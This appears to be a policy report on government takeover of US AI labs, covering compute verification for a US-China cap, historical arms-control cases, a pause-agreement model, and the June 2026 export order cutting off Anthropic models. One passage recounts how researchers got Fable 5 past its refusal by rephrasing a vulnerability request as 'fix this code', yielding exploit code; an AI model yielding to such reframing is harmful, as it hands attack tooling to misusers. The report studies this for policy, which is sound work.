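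## Verifying an agreement between state-run AI projects

If the United States and China agreed on a cap, each would want proof that the other was keeping it. Nationalization would give inspectors one owner to deal with in each country, but that owner would also control the records, buildings and staff.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Inspectors would need to know where large numbers of AI chips are, whether the chips are training a model or answering users' requests, how large each training run is, and whether anyone is doing work the country has not declared.

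*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the country's report is true. To rule out undeclared work, they have to show that known data centres had no spare capacity for a secret project, and that the country has no hidden data centre or scattered chips that could together run one. The paper considers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so inspectors could ignore most small companies and universities.

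Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that need a lot of power, and only a few companies can make the best ones. This concentration will help less as China builds its own chip industry, because inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories too.

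### Counting chips and watching buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how chip accounting could work. Each country declares its chips, and inspectors visit the data centres to count them. Cameras then show whether any chips leave, while monitors at the factories add new ones to the list. This could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. The first count is the weak point, because a country could have hidden some chips beforehand.

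Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay would set a limit on how far the chip could be from each server. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place.

Satellites can photograph new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but Baker and colleagues treat such images as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart would also rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. One with 5,000 chips might contribute to a forbidden run, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small sites.

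Power meters inside a declared site can show how heavily the chips are being used. They are much less able to show what the chips are being used for, because a state that wanted to cheat could make training draw power in the same pattern as a permitted workload.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would combine continuous checks at each site with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This is crude and would be very expensive for the owner, but checking that a chip is off is far easier than working out what it is computing.

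### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors could use compute accounting to establish the size of a training run. The data centre logs what its chips do, and inspectors check the log and work out whether the unexplained chip hours would be enough for a violation.

The more compute a country has, the more exact the checks need to be. As an invented example, suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips and the smallest forbidden run needs 20 million chip-hours. The data centre has 108 million chip-hours available over 90 days, so inspectors must account for at least 88 million of them, or about 81%, to rule out such a run. If the country has ten such data centres and can spread a run across all of them, inspectors must account for about 98% of the total.

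Inspectors could test the log by repeating parts of the work. Labs normally save copies of a model during training. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies, start from the first, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the second. If the log were false for 2% of the intervals between copies, a random sample of 100 intervals would include at least one false one about 87% of the time.

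However, the inspector might not recognize a false interval. Code and data could be designed to fool such partial checks, a problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. The work would also have to be repeated in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Devices on or beside the chips

Security features built into the chips could log their activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but insecure chips might need replacing and each country would have to trust the supplier. Chinese officials would doubt a reporting feature designed by Nvidia, just as American officials would doubt one designed by Huawei.

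Devices separate from the chips might be easier to agree on, because both countries could examine them. One kind would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Another would put a tamper-proof processor beside each chip to save snapshots of its memory. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But in mid-2025 Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around both built-in and separate devices unless much more research was done to secure them.

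A simpler idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while serving a model mostly means sending text in and out. Inspectors could let each group of 128 chips communicate quickly internally but only slowly with the outside, so the group could answer users but not efficiently join a large training run. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, because much of that computing looks like ordinary serving.

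### Asking people

Inspectors could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers, and national intelligence agencies could look for evidence themselves. These methods need no new technology, and a single engineer could reveal a site that inspectors didn't know about. Baker and colleagues warn that it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

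### What a takeover would change

Most of these proposals would still be relevant after nationalization. Scher and Thiergart already assume that governments are heavily involved in AI development and that any cheater would be a well-resourced state. But nationalization would change how well each method worked.

| Method | How a takeover could help | How it could hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | One owner can combine every lab's inventory | Lenders and outside auditors no longer check the inventory |
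| Satellites and power | A merged project may have fewer, larger sites to watch | A military base gives the state a reason to hide a building's purpose |
| Site inspection | The government can open its own buildings without a court order | Officials may keep foreigners out to protect other secrets |
| Checks on training records | Every site can use the same kind of log | One authority can falsify all the logs, or classify the code and data |
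| Devices on or beside chips | The government can order every site to install them | The armed forces may refuse foreign devices near military work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Inspectors can ask for one complete staff list | Vetted staff may be more loyal, and face prison for talking |

Nationalization mostly helps with verifying declared work, but its worst drawbacks arise in detecting undeclared work. A listed company that secretly spent $10 billion on a data centre would have to deceive its auditors and shareholders, whereas a government could put the same spending in a classified budget. A company's customers also provide some independent evidence about its models.

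After a takeover, a civilian agency would be more likely than a defence ministry to keep outside auditors and customers, which would preserve much of this evidence. But even a private lab can do classified work in places that inspectors are not allowed to enter, so keeping the labs private would not solve the problem.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

State secrecy does not always prevent inspection, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed in 1988. They had agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and American officials said they could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough to verify compliance.

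*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes the two methods in dispute, one of which used distant seismic stations to measure ground shaking. Experts originally expected 95% of its estimates to fall between half and twice the explosion's true size, and they had to correct for differences in rock. A formula based on Nevada's rock gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

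The American government preferred to measure the size of nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. But if the technicians misjudged the distance between the cable and the bomb by one metre, the estimate for a test near the limit could be wrong by about 50 kilotons.

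To settle the matter, each country let the other's specialists measure one of its nuclear tests, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* notes that this was the first time scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories had worked together. The scientists were vetted employees of secret state programmes. The Soviets even let the Americans bring their own drilling rig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

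In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet instruments had measured 140 kilotons, the planned size. American officials insisted that the test had complied with the treaty. After the second test, the White House nevertheless said that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988). The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, after the two governments had agreed on detailed inspection rules.

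Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle was political. They think seismic methods could have been about as accurate as CORRTEX if the two sides had exchanged data and put instruments inside the Soviet Union. But some American officials wanted to continue testing, and arguments about measurement helped them delay a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only on tests that a country announces in advance. The agency running a national AI project could similarly keep asking for better devices because it did not want a cap at all.

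The United States and China could try a similar experiment with AI. Each could carry out a training run of known size while the other's specialists measured it, so that both learned how large the measurement errors were before either accused the other of cheating. Even quite inaccurate measurements might deter violations. With the original seismic method, a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the limit, and was just as likely to look like 600 kilotons or more. But the experiment would help only with verifying declared training runs, not with finding data centres that the host had kept secret.

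### Biopreparat

A state can hide a banned weapons programme inside a civilian organisation, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug company, a year later. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, the company had some 40 research and production sites, and about half of its staff developed weapons while the rest worked on cures and antidotes.

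*Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. Almost 50 institutes and factories worked on it under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Foreign governments had suspicions, but they learned the full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The second defector, Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's deputy director. He writes in *Biohazard* that nearly every important government institution took part.

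State control made it much easier for the Soviet Union to conceal Biopreparat's biological weapons programme. The ministries that might have exposed a private company were helping to hide the work, and Biopreparat had no independent shareholders or auditors. But the case doesn't show whether inspections would have worked, because the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for any. American and British experts first visited some of Biopreparat's institutes in January 1991, after the first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had described the programme.

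Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, told interviewers that for a long time he had not known that his work violated the treaty (The Guardian, 2001). If an inspector had asked him then whether he was violating it, he might have sincerely denied it. Inspectors of an AI project should therefore ask staff about facts they are likely to know, such as how many chips they used and for how long, and then judge whether the answers indicate a violation.

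A large AI data centre is harder to hide than a microbiology laboratory, so the greater danger may be forbidden work inside a declared site. Biopreparat made real medicines while developing biological weapons, and a state AI lab could serve chatbots to the public while using some of the same chips to train a secret model. Satellites would be of little help in detecting this, so inspectors would have to rely on compute accounting and human sources.

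### How long an agreement could last

Even if inspectors could detect cheating, they would have to do so in time for the other country to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long they would have. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to pause work on more capable AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind and learns partly from its own research and partly from the leader. Because it has less to learn from the leader as it catches up, it would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped.

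During the pause, both countries keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. The "clock" in the paper's title refers to this shrinking catch-up time.

Gan then asks whether monitoring could still deter cheating. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time and 1 if it does. Let *q* be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating does not pay if:

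2.5 ≥ 1 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*)

Deterrence requires *q*, the probability that inspectors discover a secret project in time for the other country to respond, to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. If inspectors would discover such a project at an average rate of *m* times a month and the other country has *w* months to respond, then *q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*). The product *mw* must therefore be at least 0.383, so the less time the other country has to respond, the higher the discovery rate must be.

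Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Each country gains 1.5 from an agreement compared with a race, so neither will accept a reduction larger than that. This limits *m* to about 0.056 and means that *w* must be at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Most a country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
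| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The two costs become equal at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. If the follower's verified safety research matched the leader's, the agreement would last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and so worth more. For comparison, Finke's proposed cap on training has a first term of five years.

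The date depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, including the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. A 32% chance of being caught leaves a 68% chance that a secret project would go undetected, which few defence ministries would find reassuring. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader but lose the longer race after the pause ended. The follower would gain from cheating only if its temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps because it could use the lead to coerce others.

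When cooperation is possible also depends on the assumed danger of AI. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the paper's simulation of a race gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Whether state control changes the result

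Gan's model has only two players, so it already assumes that each government can make all its labs comply. A takeover would make that assumption more realistic. It could also change several of the model's inputs, though not always in the same direction:

- The cost of monitoring might fall if inspectors had fewer sites and better records to check, or rise if the project moved to military bases. Halving it extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement.
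- A government that owned its labs could order them to restart quickly after discovering a violation. With a one-month delay, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8.
- Tighter security could slow the spread of ideas to the follower. If ideas spread half as fast, the follower needs 14.9 months to catch up at the start instead of 12.
- A takeover might lead China to pool its own labs and build more data centres. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for an agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

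Gan also counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the security risk, which state control would probably increase. The paper cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure. An inspector who learns how a data centre gets its power also learns how to sabotage it, and the danger would be greater if the same building held military AI models. Gan's model also assumes that inspectors' findings are always true and public. A classified project would make both less likely, since officials might not want to reveal how they had discovered a violation.

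A government could most usefully change the assumption that both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If they stopped, the time needed to catch up would no longer shrink. A state that owned its labs could stop ordering chips for them, while one that regulated private labs would need legal power over their purchases. Either way, inspectors would have to check that no new chips were arriving. They could do this with cameras and factory records, without seeing classified code.

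## Allied access to models under government control

The claims about escalation and treaties mainly concern China. The claim about allies losing access concerns countries such as Britain, Germany and Estonia, whose governments and companies already use American models. The best evidence about access to models comes from June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

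### Four kinds of access

An ally's citizens and companies can use a model over the internet, and its security agencies can use a version that the developer does not release to the public. The developer can run the model in a data centre on the ally's territory, or the ally can hold the weights and run the model on its own hardware.

| Kind of access | Who can withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
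| Public use over the internet | The developer, a cloud company that resells the model, or the US government by an order to either | Within hours |
| Restricted use by a security agency | The developer, or the US government | Within hours; either can also withhold the next version |
| Hosting on the ally's territory | The developer, if it holds the encryption keys, or the US government by an order to the developer | Hours to days |
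| Possession of the weights | Nobody can easily take back the copy, but the developer or the US government can stop updates | The copy keeps working but slowly becomes outdated |

An ally that hosts a model on its own territory can still lose access to it. Servers in Frankfurt may keep German data in Germany, but a developer that controls access to the model can shut it down from California, and American courts can punish the developer for disobeying an order to do so.

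An ally with a copy of the weights could not suddenly lose access to the model, but it would still need new versions. Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average, so after that time an ally with a frozen copy of the best American model might be no better equipped than China. Washington would also have a good reason to refuse to share the weights, since every extra copy gives spies another place to steal them from.

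### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026. Because the model is so good at finding software flaws, the company offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations time to repair their systems before attackers find the same flaws. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) reports that the project has about 40 members, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and that the original group included no EU organizations. On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, went to the public.

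Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

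Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

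The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is in the Commerce Department's regulations and allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that the department used a rule about particular countries to restrict people from all countries.

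The order also applied inside the United States. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent US resident. A French engineer on a work visa in Ohio therefore came under the same ban as her colleagues in Lyon. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

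It is doubtful whether using a model remotely is an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that remote use of cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

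The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to a release of the technology. But Harvard Law Review notes that the same regulations do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code. The department could also argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology, but that would better justify blocking those answers than banning the whole model. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's powers.

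A takeover would remove most of this legal uncertainty. A government that owned the developer could decide whom to serve without stretching export law.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many customers had also built the models into their own software, and the National Law Review warned companies that foreign employees might be using Fable 5 indirectly through a sales platform or a coding tool.

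The ban may have been shorter because American companies also lost service and had reason to complain. If developers learn to check nationality, a future administration could cut off only foreigners and face fewer complaints at home.

### The disputed security reason

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, although the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says that it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and that nobody genuinely asked it to cooperate.

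According to CEPA, the researchers took code with known flaws, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked several models to review it for security problems. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Anthropic confirms that this kind of prompting led the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The dispute is about how much this mattered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But it also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the company improved them.

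Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He added that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global's report of his testimony includes no details of the evaluation.

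Allied governments therefore had little evidence to judge the danger or guess which model might be restricted next. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which would have made guessing even harder.

### When access returned

Accounts differ on when access returned, partly because some give the day the government lifted a restriction and others give the day users could log in again.

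| Users | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected US companies and agencies | Government approval on 26 June; Anthropic had restored access by 30 June | 1 July |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Exempt from the licence requirement from 26 June | Controls lifted on 30 June |
| The public worldwide | Not on general release | 1 July |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Controls lifted on 30 June, but Anthropic was still arranging access with the government | 1 July |
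| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The European Commission confirmed access on 10 September | 1 July |

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and agencies in the first group. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates their return to 30 June, four days after the approval. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, gives 30 June for Fable 5, but that is the day the controls ended, and Anthropic restored service a day later. The often-quoted 18 days also end on 30 June. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) withdrew an earlier report that Fable 5 had come back around 18 or 19 June.

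Both of Lutnick's later letters left the government free to change its decisions. In the 26 June letter, he reserved the right to alter the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The 30 June letter lifted the controls because Anthropic had promised to report security risks and to work with the government on releasing future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

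### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a "small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that the release was limited to the United States. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and expected to release the models more widely within weeks.

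Such a request may be worse for an ally than a formal order. Anthropic's customer could ask a court to strike down Lutnick's letter, but a foreign company that could not use GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge. The request was also not entirely voluntary in practice, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process.

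### Allied reactions and the NATO summit

ENISA was about to become the first EU body in Project Glasswing when the order arrived. Anthropic had told the European Commission at the end of May that it would admit the agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). In early July, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) presumed that the EU would regain its access, but the Commission did not confirm this for another ten weeks. The order was only one cause of the delay. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of argument between the EU and Anthropic over the type and scope of access.

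Some other allies lost access to a model they were already using. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many close allies had been relying on Mythos for cybersecurity work. It quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the order "baffling" given that the same administration was willing to loosen controls on chip sales to China. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

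Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. French politicians were blunter. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, said that "the AI wars have started", and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." These quotations come from an essay for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its more practical objection is that the order applied to a French engineer protecting a power grid but not to an American criminal.

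On 5 July, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington had moved from export controls to letting more allies use Mythos through Project Glasswing. Stanciuc expected Trump to have unusual leverage at the upcoming NATO summit in Ankara because his government decided which allies could use the most advanced models. Britain was among the few countries able to evaluate Mythos early, and EU institutions had openly demanded access.

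The official agenda was expected to barely mention the dispute. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that "NATO needs to adapt" to the new threats and argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. But allies that have to wait for Washington's permission may not be able to move first.

At the G7 summit in France in June, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Such a scheme could reassure the countries included, but Chatham House expects it to make the others more afraid of falling behind.

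The problem returned in September, though it was less severe. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos. According to ECO, a British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was a sign of things to come. British officials also worried that American companies were becoming more restrictive towards foreign institutions, in line with Trump's views. Neither report mentions a new American order, so Anthropic may have limited access on its own initiative.

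### What a takeover would change

CEPA concludes from the June order that access to American AI is now "a foreign policy lever" that Washington can use immediately, leaving others no meaningful recourse. On this view, a takeover would make the lever easier to use. A president who wanted a trade concession from Brussels could let ENISA's access lapse without first finding a security reason.

Private ownership did not protect allies' access in June. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. It had reportedly refused earlier requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but this gave foreign users only a little more time.

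However, private ownership did help foreign users in some ways. Anthropic published its objections within hours, and a customer could sue. The company also wanted its foreign revenue back, so it had a strong reason to keep negotiating. Foreign users could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover, or to a competitor's. After a takeover of all the labs, one office could cut off every new American model at once, and its staff would have much less reason to complain in public.

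A takeover could also make access easier, because a foreign agency would need one permission instead of two. Suppose the agency has an 80% chance of persuading the company and the same chance of persuading the government. If the decisions are independent, it has a 64% chance of persuading both. After a takeover, its chance of access would be 80% if the government were as willing as before. But a government that relied on the model for its own spying might be harder to persuade. If the agency's chance of persuading it fell below 64%, the takeover would have made access less likely.

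The other argument for a government owner is that it could guarantee access by treaty. The United States did something similar for Britain with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had ended their cooperation, but a 1958 agreement, still in force, allowed them to share weapon designs again. State ownership was compatible with close and lasting access for one ally. But Britain had to wait 12 years, and by then it had tested its own hydrogen bomb, which made it a more useful partner. Few allies could offer as much in AI, and even a two-year wait would be too long.

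A government can also promise access to a model it does not own if it has the legal power to make the developer supply it. Ownership would mainly help if the developer was unwilling, as Anthropic may have been with Mythos 5.1. A promise not to interfere would be simpler, and would have been enough in June, when Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers.

### What a guarantee would need

Some of the necessary terms can be inferred from the questions left open in June. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick about the order. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, when the government had first raised its concerns and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access, how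 long that would take and who would decide. An allied government would want most of these answers in writing before it built a hospital system or a cyber defence around an American model.

A useful guarantee would probably cover at least the following:

- **New versions.** A promise of access to Mythos 5 was already losing value when Mythos 5.1 appeared. The guarantee could instead give an allied agency each new version within, say, 30 days of the first comparable American agency.
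- **Notice.** The United States could promise 60 days' warning and written reasons before withdrawing a model. It would want an exception for emergencies, but an emergency order could expire after two weeks unless officials renewed it and showed the ally their evidence.
- **Continuity.** The government should try the narrowest restriction first. In June the eventual solution was a new filter, which according to Anthropic blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and leaves the rest of the model available. If a whole model had to go, the previous version should stay in service.
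- **Staff.** A guarantee to a British agency is worth less if its Polish or Indian employees cannot use the model. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the foreign employees of approved organizations, so the department has already found a way to do this.
- **A remedy.** Somebody other than the American government would have to be able to decide that it had broken its promise, and the ally would have to get something in return.

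The remedy is the hardest term to write. International arbitration can take years, and money would not help a country whose networks were under attack when it lost access. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes before they become serious, but such a group could not make Washington restore access. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could threaten to withhold chip industry supplies that the United States needs, but doing so would hurt them too, and Estonia could not make a similar threat.

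The United States would also insist on an exception for national security. The exception in the main world trade agreement lets a member take certain actions that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, and American governments have long maintained that only the member can judge what is necessary. If an AI treaty contained the same words, Lutnick could have sent the same letter without violating the treaty.

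A stronger remedy would be to store an encrypted copy of the weights in the ally's territory and give the keys to a third party, who would release them to the ally if the service stopped without good cause. The ally could then keep using the model without Washington's cooperation. But a government that had taken over its labs to protect the weights from theft would be very reluctant to agree. It would probably be much more willing to promise notice and written reasons for any cutoff.

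## Allied access to computing power

Access to American models would not guarantee an ally enough compute, and losing that access would not take away the chips it already owned. A developer can switch off a model remotely, but a chip that a German company has installed in Frankfurt will keep working whatever the US government decides, and it can run a French or Chinese open-weight model as well as an American one.

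A government that wants to deny compute to another country therefore mostly has to stop the sale of new chips, and the effect builds slowly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. If that continued, a country that could buy no new chips would see its share of the total fall by more than two-thirds in a year. The law is also clearer for chips than for models. Shipping a chip abroad is certainly an export, but using a model over the internet may not be, as the dispute over the June order showed.

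### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI traced the chips through customs records and data on domestic production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same data, puts the US share of compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78%. According to the report, China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

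People still often quote an older set of figures: 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses these figures, which come from a count of known chip clusters in 2025. The count was far from complete. The paper's chart shows about 1.4 million "H100 equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 together, whereas Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. The difference between 15% and 10% is therefore not good evidence that China's share has shrunk. According to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the United States had 50% in 2025, which is well below the other estimates.

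All these figures measure compute by location, and ownership is even more concentrated in American hands. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are in allied countries, so a chip in Dublin may count as Irish compute but belong to a company in Seattle.

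Taking over the labs would not give the US government most AI computing hardware, because other users have most of it, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. To affect what allies can buy or rent, the government would also have to use its power over chip designers and cloud companies.

### Government orders first

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make labs report their safety tests, also lets a president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. The law protects the company if other customers sue over the delay. The power covers companies in the United States, so officials could not give orders to a factory in Taiwan. But they could give them to Nvidia, which decides who gets the chips that Taiwanese factories make for it. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and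 that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

Priority orders would matter to allies mainly when chips are scarce, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reported in May that American AI companies could not get enough of them. As an invented example, suppose a chip designer can supply a million chips next year and has promised 500,000 to the American labs, 300,000 to other American customers and 200,000 to customers in allied countries. If the government takes over the labs and keeps their existing orders, the allies still get 200,000. If it instead demands priority for 700,000 chips for its project, only 300,000 are left. The allies get 120,000 of these if the designer cuts all other orders by the same proportion, and none if it fills its other American orders first.

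The president could use the same power for a private lab with a defence contract. But a takeover would make it easier to argue that the lab's chips were for national defence, and officials would have more reason to try because the project would be their own. Officials who review chip sales to China must already refuse any that would divert supplies from American customers, according to the Institute for Progress, another think tank. Applying that test to sales to allies would be a major political step, though it would require little administrative change.

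### Export rules toward partners

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could not buy them. Most countries, including NATO members such as Poland and Estonia, were in the middle tier, which limited how many chips each country could have. An alliance with the United States therefore did not guarantee easy access. The rule also required American cloud companies that wanted a general permit to keep at least half their AI compute in the United States.

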